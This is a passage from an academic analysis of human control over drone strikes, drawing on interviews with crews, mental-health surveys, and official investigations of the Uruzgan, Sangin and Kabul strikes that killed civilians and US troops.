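Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, treats moral distance as a problem of knowledge. Following Aristotle, he holds people responsible for an act only if nobody forces them and they know what they are doing. The airmen who bombed Hiroshima saw smoke and fire but not the people burning, so in an important sense they did not know what they were doing. Drone crews, however, spend most of their time watching. They may see a man eat, greet his friends and play with his children, and begin to imagine his life. Coeckelbergh calls this "empathic bridging". He thinks it weakens the effect of distance, though he does not claim that it generally stops crews from killing. He draws mostly on philosophy, psychology and press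 interviews with pilots.

If crews' reactions depend on their physical distance from the target, they should feel little after a strike and almost never refuse one. If video makes the target feel close despite that distance, crews should react more strongly when the video is sharper or when they have watched the target for longer.

### How a crew comes to know its target

Cullen, who was an Air Force fighter pilot, studied how crews form a view of a target in *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*, his 2011 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He combined ethnography, the close observation of people at work, with the history of the aircraft. He describes finding and killing a target as the work of a "distributed crew", whose members turn information into new forms and pass it on. Mindell, who supervised the thesis, writes in *War Robots Don’t Have Minds of Their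 Own* that more than 150 people support one round-the-clock patrol. He argues that operators' experience comes as much from their social relationships as from the machinery.

Suppose a sensor operator sees a man carrying something long and says it might be a shovel. A screener types "possible weapon" into a chat room, the mission intelligence coordinator reads this out, and the pilot tells the controller on the ground that there may be an armed man. Nobody has lied, but the pilot's report leaves out the possibility that the object is a shovel. The chat can make such losses more likely. Mark McCurley, a former Predator pilot, recalls that messages arrived in streams and scrolled off the screen, so he could miss something vital if he didn't follow them closely. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Jevglevskaja and Galliott, 2019), which collects published accounts by American and British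 operators, compares typing while flying to texting while driving. It stresses that people still have to interpret even a sharp picture and negotiate over what it shows.

Crews do not always keep to their formal roles in this negotiation. Cullen attributes their actions to experience, skill, trust in automation and social ties as well as to official policy. Mark Russell's review of *Reaper Force*, Peter Lee's book about British crews, gives an example. A Royal Air Force crew and the controller on the ground both considered a target valid. The senior mission intelligence coordinator, an acting sergeant outside the aircrew and the most junior person in the process, stopped the strike by pointing out that the supposed parcel on the target's back was a child.

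Some crew members took turns napping for 20 minutes. Brandon Bryant, a former American sensor operator, says he learned to read novels on duty, glancing up at his seven screens every minute or two.

### What crews told Campo and Lee

*Distance in War* (Campo, 2015) examined the moral-distance thesis through interviews with 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 American squadrons, all of whom had killed someone by remote control. Campo was an Air Force officer who had flown the F-16, the Predator and the Reaper. Air Force researchers, including the psychologist Wayne Chappelle, supported the study. Campo sorted the answers into emotional, social and cognitive reactions and compared them across people's backgrounds, missions and equipment.

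After their first kill, 94 per cent of respondents reported some reaction, and nearly three quarters reported an emotional one. The 94 per cent includes people who felt pride or excitement, so the third who reported negative emotions is a better measure of unease. Nearly a quarter had mixed feelings about a single strike, typically because they were glad to have helped friendly troops but sorry to have taken a life.

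About 4 per cent of Campo's interviewees, or four or five people, had avoided a strike because they did not want to kill. Half of them told their commanders and half hid it. The true share may be higher, since Campo interviewed only people who had killed, which excluded anyone who had avoided every strike. Grossman's finding that nobody refuses to kill at long range therefore does not hold for drones. Remote crews may still find killing easier than infantry do, which would fit his thesis that distance makes killing easier. Campo acknowledges that he had no comparable data on fighter pilots or snipers.

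Campo also found no support for part of Coeckelbergh's idea. Neither high-definition video nor tracking the target for a long time made a measurable difference to how crews reacted. The strongest reactions followed missions in which friendly troops were in danger, or in which a strike harmed or nearly harmed civilians. Crews did feel close to people thousands of miles away, but often these were American soldiers they had never met. These results are not decisive, because Campo measured feelings after a kill, whereas Coeckelbergh was writing about a barrier beforehand, and a sample of 111 could miss a moderate effect.

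Crew at the same distance from their targets reacted differently. Former fighter and bomber pilots reported negative emotions after 10 per cent of first kills, former transport and reconnaissance pilots after 44 per cent, and crew who had never flown or deployed before after 37 per cent. Campo reports in his article that the differences between these groups were not statistically significant, though he gives them more weight in his dissertation. Crew from squadrons that did not usually socialise after missions were over three times as likely to report negative emotions as those from squadrons that did. Socialising may help, or squadrons that look after their people may also be more likely to socialise.

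The most useful finding about control comes from twenty-two people who described being directed to strike when something "did not feel right". They looked further and then recommended, or demanded, a different course, and the strikes did not happen. They all believed that civilians would almost certainly have been hurt otherwise. These accounts show that a crew can gather its own evidence and refuse, but Campo had no independent check on them. He also asked about strikes that people had nearly carried out, so crew members who should have had doubts but did not would have had nothing to tell him.

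*The Distance Paradox* draws on research that Lee, an academic at the University of Portsmouth, carried out between July 2016 and February 2018. He observed the two British Reaper squadrons and conducted 90 interviews, some with crew members' spouses and partners. He sat behind a sensor operator who guided a missile onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the half-minute the missile was in flight, then said, "My heart's beating out of my chest!"

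Lee describes a paradox in which aircrew have never been so far from their targets, yet see them about as well as First World War pilots did. In January 1918 the British pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards, and Lee thinks the Reaper's best view is similar to McCudden's. This is roughly right in daylight. A person with normal eyesight can separate details about 2.7 centimetres apart at 100 yards, and a camera view 50 metres wide has pixels of about 4 centimetres. At night the comparison can greatly overstate what crews see. An infrared camera that blurs details smaller than 26 centimetres shows about as much as the naked eye sees in daylight from 900 metres.

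The British crews' reactions varied widely, with most people in the middle. Two could no longer kill even a lawful target. One of them, whom Lee calls Jake, had to choose which of two men to hit and asked himself what right he had to decide. Another crew member described being "absolutely cold" during strikes, with his heart rate barely changing. These crew members had the same aircraft and the same kind of screen, so the technology cannot have determined how they felt.

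Operating remotely piloted aircraft may have shaped how crews see, as Ihde and Verbeek's mediation theory would predict. A former crew member called Ken told Lee that when he watches police helicopter footage on television, his heart speeds up and he starts planning how to attack the car.

### What insiders see and miss

Crew members probably spoke more frankly to Campo than they would have to a journalist, because he knew the job and the jargon. But he was also a lieutenant colonel in their service, and they had good reason to present themselves as serious professionals. All 111 crew members rejected any comparison with video games, but an anonymous operator in a documentary compared flying the Predator to playing the same level of the same game every day for four years.

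Lee was an outsider, but he needed the Royal Air Force's permission. His interviews with partners are a valuable check, because a husband or wife sees the crew member who comes home and can't speak. Cullen was only partly an outsider. As a fighter pilot he could follow what crews were doing, but fighter pilots had a stake in whether the crews' work counted as real flying. None of the three could ask the people the crews watched on camera whether the crews had understood them correctly.

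Jevglevskaja and Galliott warn against generalising from any of this. Their collection includes accounts that fit almost every popular image of the drone operator. Bryant found it hard to guide a missile onto men he had watched with their families, and called them "good daddies". Colonel Scott Brenton, a Reaper pilot, said he felt no emotional attachment to the enemy and had a duty to carry out. Matt Martin, a Predator pilot, was almost ashamed of the thrill he felt as he prepared to fire. Few operators have spoken publicly, and only three had written whole books by 2019, so commentators keep quoting the same handful of people. Those who speak out, whether whistleblowers or proud veterans, are unlikely to be typical.

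### Diagnoses and questionnaires

Medical surveys cover far more people. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared all 709 of the US Air Force's remote pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft between 2003 and 2011, according to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (2013). They looked at 12 outcomes, ranging from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to relationship problems. At least one was on record for 8.2 per cent of the remote pilots and 6 per cent of the others. UAS Vision's *UAS Pilots Have Same Mental Health Rates as Jet Pilots* gives the remote pilots' unadjusted rate as 60 per cent higher. The difference was no longer significant after Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental-health problems. But only about 58 remote pilots had any of the 12 outcomes on record, which is too few to rule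 out a moderate difference in any one of them.

Air Force records up to June 2019 cover 2,687 remote pilots, 13,384 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed, and 6,793 sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators. The table compares each group's rate of new diagnoses with that in the rest of the Air Force, adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments. A value of 1 means the same rate.

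| Diagnosis | Remote pilots | Pilots of crewed aircraft | Sensor operators and coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental or behavioural problem | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Fatigue | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| Sleep disorder | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

Remote pilots had fewer than half as many mental and behavioural diagnoses as other airmen, but about 40 per cent more than pilots of crewed aircraft. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because anyone who had ever been a remote pilot counted as one throughout their career, so the remote pilots' total would include diagnoses from earlier jobs. Sensor operators and coordinators had 32 per cent more PTSD diagnoses than other airmen.

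Low rates of diagnosed mental disorders among pilots are hard to interpret because a diagnosis can damage a pilot's career. Pilots with a mental disorder lose their flying status until treatment succeeds and they obtain a waiver, and many then wait between three months and a year before flying again. Suppose 6% of pilots have a disorder and a third of them see a doctor, while 4% of other airmen have one and three quarters of them do. Medical records would show a rate of 2% for pilots and 3% for other airmen, even though disorders were more common among pilots. However, pilots may actually be healthier than other airmen, since the Air Force screens out many vulnerable people before training them.

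Some evidence suggests that diagnosis rates depend heavily on pilots' willingness to report problems. In 2015 the Air Force began a programme to improve morale among remote crews. That year diagnoses of sleep disorders doubled among remote pilots and rose by nearly 170 per cent among pilots of crewed aircraft, who were not the focus of the programme. Pilots' sleep is unlikely to have worsened that much in a single year. More of them probably decided it was safe to report sleep problems, which are easier to admit than depression.

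Questionnaires avoid some of this if people trust that their answers are confidential. In 2014, Chappelle and colleagues found moderate to extreme symptoms of PTSD in 4.3 per cent of American remote crew, as Campo notes, and later work put the share meeting the symptom criteria above 6 per cent. For comparison, Lee gives a rate of 6.9 per cent for British personnel on the ground in Afghanistan between 2007 and 2009. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 41 operators in Israel, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level for a diagnosis, though a few operators could still have had serious symptoms.

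A recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, describes the rate of PTSD among drone operators as comparable to that in some combat troops and sometimes higher. It cites a rate of 8.2 per cent among US Army operators within 24 months, which would be well above the rates in the Air Force surveys. Otto and Webber reported the same figure for all 12 of their outcomes together, which may be a coincidence but is a reason to check the original before relying on it.

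### Killing, watching and working shifts

Fitzsimmons and Sangha, in *Killing in High Definition*, blame crews' stress mainly on watching the deaths they cause and on commuting between war and home. They quote an airman whose unit followed a bomb-maker for weeks and saw him play football in his yard with his two little girls. They also cite a survey in which 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots, 41 per cent of sensor operators and 39 per cent of mission intelligence coordinators reported high stress. But the survey offers limited support for their explanation because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Many RPA Operators Feel under High Stress*, the researchers linked the symptoms more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat.

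Killing clearly does affect some people. One of Campo's interviewees could not talk to his wife on the night after a strike, began four days later to think about the dead man's child, and broke down after two weeks. Chappelle told Live Science's *Drone Wars* that he had not seen or heard of anyone becoming desensitised to firing weapons. (His view is not independent of Campo's, since he helped with that study.)

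Watching can also harm people who fire nothing. A sensor operator told Lee about returning from a school trip with children and, eighteen hours later, watching a prisoner being beheaded and being unable to stop it. Another crew member said the hardest times were when a strike did not go ahead and a dangerous person got away. An Air Force surgeon reported that nearly one in five American imagery analysts had witnessed a rape within the past year. Crews often keep watching after a strike. A former fast-jet pilot described seeing a relative fall to the ground and sob until their body convulsed. The crew of a conventional aircraft would usually have left too soon to see this.

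Tiredness is the most common complaint. British crews nominally worked six days on and three off, though Lee found that they rarely got that much time off. Their partners thought crews could serve at most two and a half to three years without a long break, but some people had served for five, six or seven. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* reports a survey in which British crews named features of shift work among their greatest sources of stress.

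Armed forces normally give units time between deployments to rest and train, which the Pentagon calls "dwell". The Pentagon aims for three months of dwell for each month deployed. Remote crews never leave home, so for years they had no protected dwell. The first squadron to get any received 60 days in October 2020. Schmitt, an Air Force pilot with more than 2,500 hours on the Predator and Reaper, calculates in *Flipping the Script* that rotating four squadrons this way gives only 0.3 months of dwell for each month of combat. He writes that a Reaper squadron trains for two months before six months of combat, while a fighter squadron trains for at least 18.

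Crews must also write reports, supervise airmen and complete training between flights. In research Schmitt cites, crews rated these extra duties and being "deployed" at home as more stressful than combat and firing weapons. Schmitt once worried during a shift about catching a flight to his own wedding.

Crews get too little rest because there are too few of them for the missions they fly. With four squadrons, the Air Force can rest one while three fight. To meet the Pentagon's goal with three still in combat, it would need twelve. It could fly fewer missions instead, but commanders want more Reapers than it can provide.

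France, like the US Army, sends its drone crews to the theatre of operations instead of having them commute from home, as *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021) explains. A careful comparison of French crews with American crews who go home each day might show how much the daily return matters. Crews of the unarmed Global Hawk work shifts but kill nobody, so comparing them with Reaper crews could help separate the effects of killing from those of the schedule. These effects are very difficult to separate within a Reaper squadron, because the people who kill also watch the aftermath and work nights.

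### What distress can show about control

Both sides of the argument over drones have used crews' feelings as evidence, treating suffering as proof that crews understand what they are doing and its absence as proof that they kill thoughtlessly. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou suspects that the suffering also serves to make one-sided violence seem heroic.

Distress suggests that a person grasps that someone has died. This matters for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which depends on moral understanding. But distress does not show that the crew knew who the dead person was, had time to think or could have refused. A sensor operator may grieve for a man whom a commander misidentified, and the crew member with the steady heart rate may have checked the courtyard twice. Distress can even be a sign of too little control, as with the operator who had to watch the beheading.

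It is also unclear whether more empathy would improve crews' judgment. Empathy may prompt crew members to look again at a parcel, but it can also make them fire too readily to protect soldiers they feel close to. Conscientious people may also suffer most. *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury* argues that morally engaged operators risk "moral injury", the lasting harm of having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own beliefs. An air force that selected only people who never felt such harm might lose some of those most likely to object to a bad strike.

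Tiredness affects control more directly than sadness does, because an exhausted crew is likely to notice less. Yet few researchers have studied how well crews perform. Schmitt found that of 21 articles cited in a government audit of drone staffing and rest, 17 dealt with psychological health or well-being and one with operational effectiveness. Squadrons could fill much of this gap by recording every strike order that a crew questioned, how long the crew had been on duty and what turned out to be true. Without such records, nobody can compare the 22 strikes that Campo's interviewees say they stopped with those in which a tired crew saw nothing wrong.

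## Official investigations of strikes that went wrong

The best records of how remote crews decide on targets come from investigations of strikes that killed the wrong people. For three American strikes, the findings, transcripts and briefings are detailed enough to show what people saw, what they told one another and when they could still have stopped the attack. A person approved each strike, and no investigator blamed a faulty aircraft or missile.

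### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn, American Special Forces and Afghan troops were waiting to search the village of Khod in southern Afghanistan. About 5.5 kilometres away, two vehicles, later joined by a third, were driving down from the mountains with their lights on. Everyone in them was a civilian from a cluster of poor villages, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, but the Afghan soldiers thought the vehicles were bringing Taliban reinforcements.

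The captain commanding the ground force could not see the vehicles. He relied on intercepted Taliban radio messages whose source nobody could locate precisely, on a crewed gunship until it ran low on fuel, and on a Predator crew in Nevada. Screeners in Florida watched the Predator's video and typed what they saw into a chat room. The mission coordinator read their messages aloud, and the pilot decided what to pass on by radio to the controller beside the captain.

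The geographer Derek Gregory follows these exchanges through the Army's investigation file in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

| Time | What happened or what the screeners typed | What the crew did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | Screeners report a possible weapon | Pilot relays it at once, and the crew starts calling the passengers "military-age males" |
| 05:36–05:38 | Screeners report one child, then two | Crew objects, and the pilot relays "two possible children" |
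| 05:41 | People move about in the back of the pick-up | Pilot reports possible human shields without asking the screeners |
| 06:17 | The passengers stop to pray | Sensor operator takes this as a sign of the Taliban |
| About 06:50 | Two fighters fly over, and the vehicles turn west, away from Khod | Crew soon wonders whether they are trying to outflank the troops |
| 07:10 | Screeners say the vehicles seem to be leaving and are too far away to be flanking | Coordinator disagrees, and the pilot does not pass the message on |
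| After 07:30 | Screeners count 21 men and two possible children, later one adolescent | Pilot relays both reports |

The controller answered the last report by saying that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The two helicopter crews who were to attack knew of 21 military-age males and at least three weapons, but nobody had mentioned adolescents to them, according to an account quoted in Dead Wild Roses' *Murder, by the numbers* (2015).

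The helicopter crews also misunderstood why they had been sent. A "troops in contact" request calls aircraft to help soldiers who are exchanging fire with the enemy. The captain had asked for an "AirTIC", an informal version that brings aircraft closer in case a fight starts. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it had become an ordinary troops-in-contact call, and one of the pilots believed that a 12-man team was about to be overrun.

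At the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar, the officer on the night shift had been in the job for three weeks, and all three of his seniors were asleep. The officer who relieved him fetched a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after 08:00. Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the troops and was told 12.8 kilometres. He had seen no hostile act or intent, so he advised that there were no grounds for a strike and suggested a show of force instead. A colonel at another base was pressing for an attack because he thought the vehicles were getting closer, though he had not looked at a map. The Kandahar staff nevertheless agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

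The captain at Khod knew nothing of this plan when he cleared the helicopters to fire. He had heard that fighters were gathering and that women and children were leaving nearby villages, and he believed the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. Even in a straight line, they would have had to average 38 to 51 kilometres an hour to do so, on tracks where they had rarely exceeded 16.

The captain said he had told Kandahar of his decision between 08:20 and 08:30, but the transcripts investigators received of his reports stop at 06:50. The officer on duty insisted he would have stopped the strike if he had known. To reach the captain, Kandahar had to type a message to the Predator crew, who would radio the controller, who would ask the captain to switch on his satellite phone. This was cumbersome but possible, and probably the last good chance to prevent the attack.

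By 08:48 the helicopters had fired, and the Predator crew was wondering aloud why the survivors did not run. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) says the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, though the campaigner Swanson says the military counted only 15 or 16 dead.

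Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that this was not an attacking force. He also found that the command posts had given the captain poor analysis and waited 12 hours to report likely civilian deaths. *Midnight's Victims* (Gregory, 2023) reports that he identified 19 passages in the transcript in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a target and 13 in which it altered the screeners' assessments. The Army's special operations command raised the concern that civilian contractors working as screeners might avoid firm judgments for fear of liability. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that McHale found no sign that the screeners had harmed the decision.

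Holder (2021) argues in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that the strike went wrong because people were so intent on meeting the legal criteria for a strike that they never considered whether the passengers might not be insurgents. This describes the Predator crew well, since it treated weapons and ages as items on a checklist. But Cowan reached the right answer by asking a legal question too, whether the vehicles posed an imminent threat. The law seems to have helped him because he used it to test the case for a strike rather than to complete it.

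### Sangin, 6 April 2011

The second case took much less time. About two dozen Marines on a road patrol in Helmand province reported at 08:20 that they were under fire, and a Predator was overhead within seven minutes. *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, in the Los Angeles Times, draws on the 381-page report by the investigator, Marine Colonel Randy Newman.

The officers who would decide on a strike were watching the video at a base 12 miles away. The patrol's leader, Lieutenant Christopher Huff, had told them that his men were on the road or within 50 yards of it. But walls and ditches had forced some of the men more than 200 yards to the west, where they lay in a poppy field and shot back at the buildings they thought the fire was coming from.

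At 08:41 the pilot in Nevada reported flashes beside three figures in the field and took the figures for insurgents. An analyst in Indiana watching the same video typed that they were shooting west, away from the road. He first called them friendly, then withdrew that and wrote that he could not tell who they were, but he remained sure of the direction. His messages went to a trainee in California, who was working under the mission intelligence coordinator. The trainee and the coordinator both thought the shots were going east. The trainee asked the analyst to check again but did not pass any of this on to the drone crew.

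Passing on the messages might not have saved anyone. Three contradictory reports about who the figures were would have been hard to use, and delay is dangerous when troops are under fire. But if the pilot had heard "shooting west", he could have looked again. When he later watched the replay, he saw that the flashes pointed away from the road and could not understand how he had seen the opposite.

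The analyst could not hear the radio, so he did not know that a strike was close. At 08:49 a gunnery sergeant, using his captain's call sign, authorised the pilot to fire. Huff heard that the missile would land near "Building 58" and told his men to take cover. Another warning said it would hit in 17 seconds. A corporal found the building on his map only after that, and shouted that it was the wrong one. His message would have had to go through Huff and the base to Nevada before the sensor operator could move the laser. The last practical opportunity to prevent the mistake was therefore in the eight minutes before the order, when someone could have checked the map or relayed what the analyst had said.

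A missile from an unmanned aircraft killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and a Navy medic, Benjamin Rast. *Two U.S. Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Drone Strike* (Khan, 2011) describes them as the first people known to have died from friendly fire by such an aircraft.

Newman put much of the blame on Huff, who had lost track of his men and could have called off the strike until the missile left the aircraft. He also criticised two sergeants for inaccurate reports, but found nobody "culpably negligent or derelict". Others blamed the speed of the decision. Huff said enemy fire had mostly died down by then, and a senior Marine officer at the Pentagon called the strike "a rush to judgment".

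Newman also thought the analysts should have pressed their concerns harder. They replied that they had been trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or a possible war crime. The battalion had recently changed its procedures so that analysts' comments would not delay strikes. It seems unfair to criticise the analysts for not speaking up under rules meant to discourage it.

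### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the last days of the American withdrawal, US troops in Kabul held little more than the airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 of them and at least 170 Afghans on 26 August. CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), the transcript of a briefing, describes more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. Several suggested that the local branch of Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla. This was a poor clue because Corollas made up 80 per cent of Kabul's 700,000 vehicles, according to a 2013 police estimate that Gregory quotes.

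As many as six Reapers watched a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K. When a white Corolla stopped there, a strike cell in Qatar tracked it for eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American food charity.

| Time | What the strike cell saw | What it inferred | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | A man at the compound hands over a bag | Suspicious, because the airport bomber had used a computer bag | Ahmadi collects his boss's laptop |
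| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs | Fits a report that a cell leader is dropping off supplies | Colleagues unload the car at the charity's office |
| 14:00–15:47 | Men load the boot | Explosives | Ahmadi takes water home because his neighbourhood is short of it |
| 16:51 | A man approaches the parked car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi arrives home, and children come out to meet him |

The missile struck at 16:53. Gregory says that the strike cell's commander had authority over air strikes, but that Major General Christopher Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, gave the final approval. The cell had reported two adult men at the scene, but the strike killed three men and seven children. The youngest child was two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

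Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports his findings that the support teams could add context only through a secure chat and that a child was visible two minutes before launch. Said thought that people would easily have missed the child unless they were looking for one. Gregory replies that screeners are supposed to be looking. Google News lists a report by Cohen, Lillis and Bertrand that the CIA warned of possible children seconds before impact, which was probably too late to do anything except steer the missile away.

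General McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, told reporters that this was "not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he cited "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions are partly true, because the cell had all day to reconsider its theory of the car but only two minutes to examine the courtyard. McKenzie feared that the car could reach the airport "in a matter of moments". The airport was three kilometres away, a three-minute drive at 60 kilometres an hour, though a reporter who had been in Kabul told Said that short drives could take an hour. Waiting was risky because a later strike might have hit a moving car in a crowded street, but a few more minutes of watching would probably have revealed the children.

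Ahmadi's first stop may have been only one house away from a real threat. The next morning, militants fired rockets at the airport from a launcher hidden in a Corolla near the suspected compound. Ahmadi's boss said his own family had lived in their house for over 40 years, but that he had reported a suspicious new tenant next door. Said thought the intelligence had probably been sound, but that the cell had connected it to the wrong house and car.

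### The same tests in three strikes

The table applies the five tests drawn earlier from theories of meaningful human control.

| Test | Uruzgan | Sangin | Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Crew had reports of children and of vehicles leaving, but discounted them | Nobody deciding knew where all the Marines were | Strike cell misread the cargo and missed the children |
| Understanding of the system | Helicopter crews mistook a precaution for an emergency | Analyst did not know that a strike was close | Good for the missile, but officials misread the fireball |
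| Time | More than three hours | Eight minutes from the flashes to the order | Eight hours, but two minutes at the house |
| Power to stop | Kandahar had it but did not know it was needed | Huff had it, but the target was a building number | Commanders could have waited |
| Responsibility | Captain for the order, crew for its reports | Captain at the base for the order, Huff for his men's positions | Donahue for the approval, McKenzie for the operation |

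In these cases, people mostly misunderstood other people rather than the equipment. The missiles worked as intended, but the Uruzgan helicopter crews did not know what the captain's request meant, and the Sangin analyst did not know what the Marines were about to do. Training on the aircraft alone would not have helped the crews or the analyst.

More time did not necessarily lead to better decisions. The Kabul strike cell had about 60 times as long as the officers at Sangin and was just as wrong. In both Uruzgan and Sangin, someone watching the video raised a correct doubt in a text message, but someone else decided it was not worth mentioning over the radio. Connecting screeners directly to the radio might fix this, but it would also give a busy controller more voices to follow.

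### How watching can strengthen a mistake

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. Said named it as a cause of the Kabul strike. Confirmation bias differs from automation bias because the mistaken belief can come from the people themselves.

Probability theory shows why a long period of observation may not correct it. Evidence should change the odds of a threat only as far as it is more likely from an attacker than from an innocent person:

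*new odds* = *old odds* × *P*(evidence | threat) / *P*(evidence | no threat)

Suppose the odds that a car carries a bomb are 1 to 20, or about 5 per cent. Its driver then makes five stops, each of which an aid worker would be just as likely to make as a bomber. The stops are not evidence of a bomb, so the odds should stay at 1 to 20. If the watchers wrongly think a bomber is twice as likely to make each stop, their estimate rises to 32 to 20, or about 62 per cent.

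The people watching the vehicles in Uruzgan could interpret almost anything the passengers did as hostile. They took driving towards Khod as an attack and driving away as an attempt to outflank it. If they could not see a weapon, they assumed the passengers had hidden it under their clothes. When investigators asked the controller what the passengers could have done to prevent the strike, he said they could have "travelled north".

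A newcomer may break this pattern but can also make it worse. Cowan and the impatient colonel came to the Uruzgan video after others had been watching it for hours. Cowan asked for a distance and changed his colleagues' plan, while the colonel saw vehicles on a road and assumed they were approaching. It might be more reliable for somebody to write down, before the crew starts following a car, what would clear it of suspicion. Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, but the U.S. Department of Defense's published summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), does not describe them.

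The bias continued after the Kabul strike. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said secondary explosions made it reasonable to conclude the car had held explosives, and he called the strike "righteous". Later analysis found the fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car. Officials involved in the strike had assessed within hours that it had killed civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

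### Who answered for the deaths

After Uruzgan, four officers received reprimands that could damage their careers. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths* says two of them were senior. Two junior officers received milder letters of admonishment, according to Stars and Stripes. The Air Force did not accept that its crew was solely to blame. In a statement to reporters, the US Air Force (2010) also cited poor communication and decisions by ground units and command posts. The statement was self-interested but accurate, since the crew neither ordered the strike nor fired.

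After the Kabul strike, General McKenzie said that he was "fully responsible". Lieutenant General Said called the strike "an honest mistake", according to Stars and Stripes (2021), and found no violation of law. In December 2021 the military decided to hold nobody accountable. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that the strike team had not taken all feasible precautions and that the full report was still secret.

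An honest and reasonable mistake does not necessarily break the law of armed conflict, so Said's conclusion could be correct. But outsiders cannot check whether the mistake was reasonable without seeing the intelligence. The Intercept (2021) described the evidence behind such strikes as often "razor thin". Said also told reporters not to draw conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, because it was an urgent act of self-defence in a city. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that his own account raises questions about the whole programme's methods. That seems right at least for inferring people's intentions from their movements, which does not depend on urgency.

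Punishing a screener or a pilot may be unfair when many people each made a small error, but somebody should then be held responsible for how the group worked. At Sangin that would include whoever had decided that analysts' comments were a source of delay. Senior leaders eventually treated the Kabul strike as an organisational problem. In January 2022 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, gave officials 90 days to plan how to reduce civilian casualties. The promised help for people connected to Ahmadi came more slowly. A civil liberties lawyer told the Washington Examiner that only 11 of 144 had been relocated to the United States.

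### Whether crewed aircraft do better

Defenders of remotely piloted aircraft can reply that people on the scene make the same mistakes. In Uruzgan, crewed helicopters fired the missiles. The crew aboard the gunship had been keen to attack, and the Predator pilot said that they had started the talk of tactical manoeuvring. In September 2009, American fighter jets bombed two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz and killed dozens of civilians. Geographical Imaginations notes that the commander on the ground had reported troops in contact to keep aircraft overhead, although the tankers were 8 to 10 kilometres from his position. At Sangin, Marines on foot were shooting at buildings without being sure that the enemy was inside.

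Another reply is that remote crews leave better evidence. Newman could compare the flashes on the video with what the pilot had said, and McHale could count the passages in which a crew had convinced itself that it had a target. Pilots in a cockpit record video too, but their intelligence analysts do not usually discuss it in writing for hours. The public got much of this evidence only through freedom-of-information law, including the Uruzgan file, which the government released in 28 parts according to ACLU's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). News4JAX's *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike* (2022) reports that a New York Times lawsuit led to the release of the Kabul video.

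These arguments are good evidence against the claim that a pilot in a cockpit would have prevented all three strikes, but weaker evidence that the strikes would have happened without remote aircraft. Without the Predator's video, the captain at Khod would have had much less reason to attack vehicles 15 kilometres away, and nobody could have followed Ahmadi's car across a city that American troops had left. Remote aircraft may cause more mistaken strikes even if they are no less accurate per strike, because they create more opportunities to strike. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan also noticed from close range what the Predator crew had missed for hours, though only after they had fired.

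### The strikes nobody investigates

Three notorious failures cannot show how often remote strikes go wrong. The Kabul strike received attention because journalists could reach the house quickly, but most of the war took place in rural areas that they seldom visited (The Intercept, 2021). Savage (2021) writes in *I am suing CentCom for aerial footage* that he chose the Kabul strike for a lawsuit partly because the government had already declassified an unusual amount about it.

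Most reports of civilian deaths never lead to a full investigation. During the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, a case could go to a full investigation only if officials first assessed that a strike had more likely than not killed civilians, according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Khan v. Department of Defense* (2021), a legal complaint by a journalist seeking the records. The monitoring group Airwars later checked 70 cases in which the American-led coalition had asked it for more details. Gregory reports that the coalition accepted responsibility in three of them.

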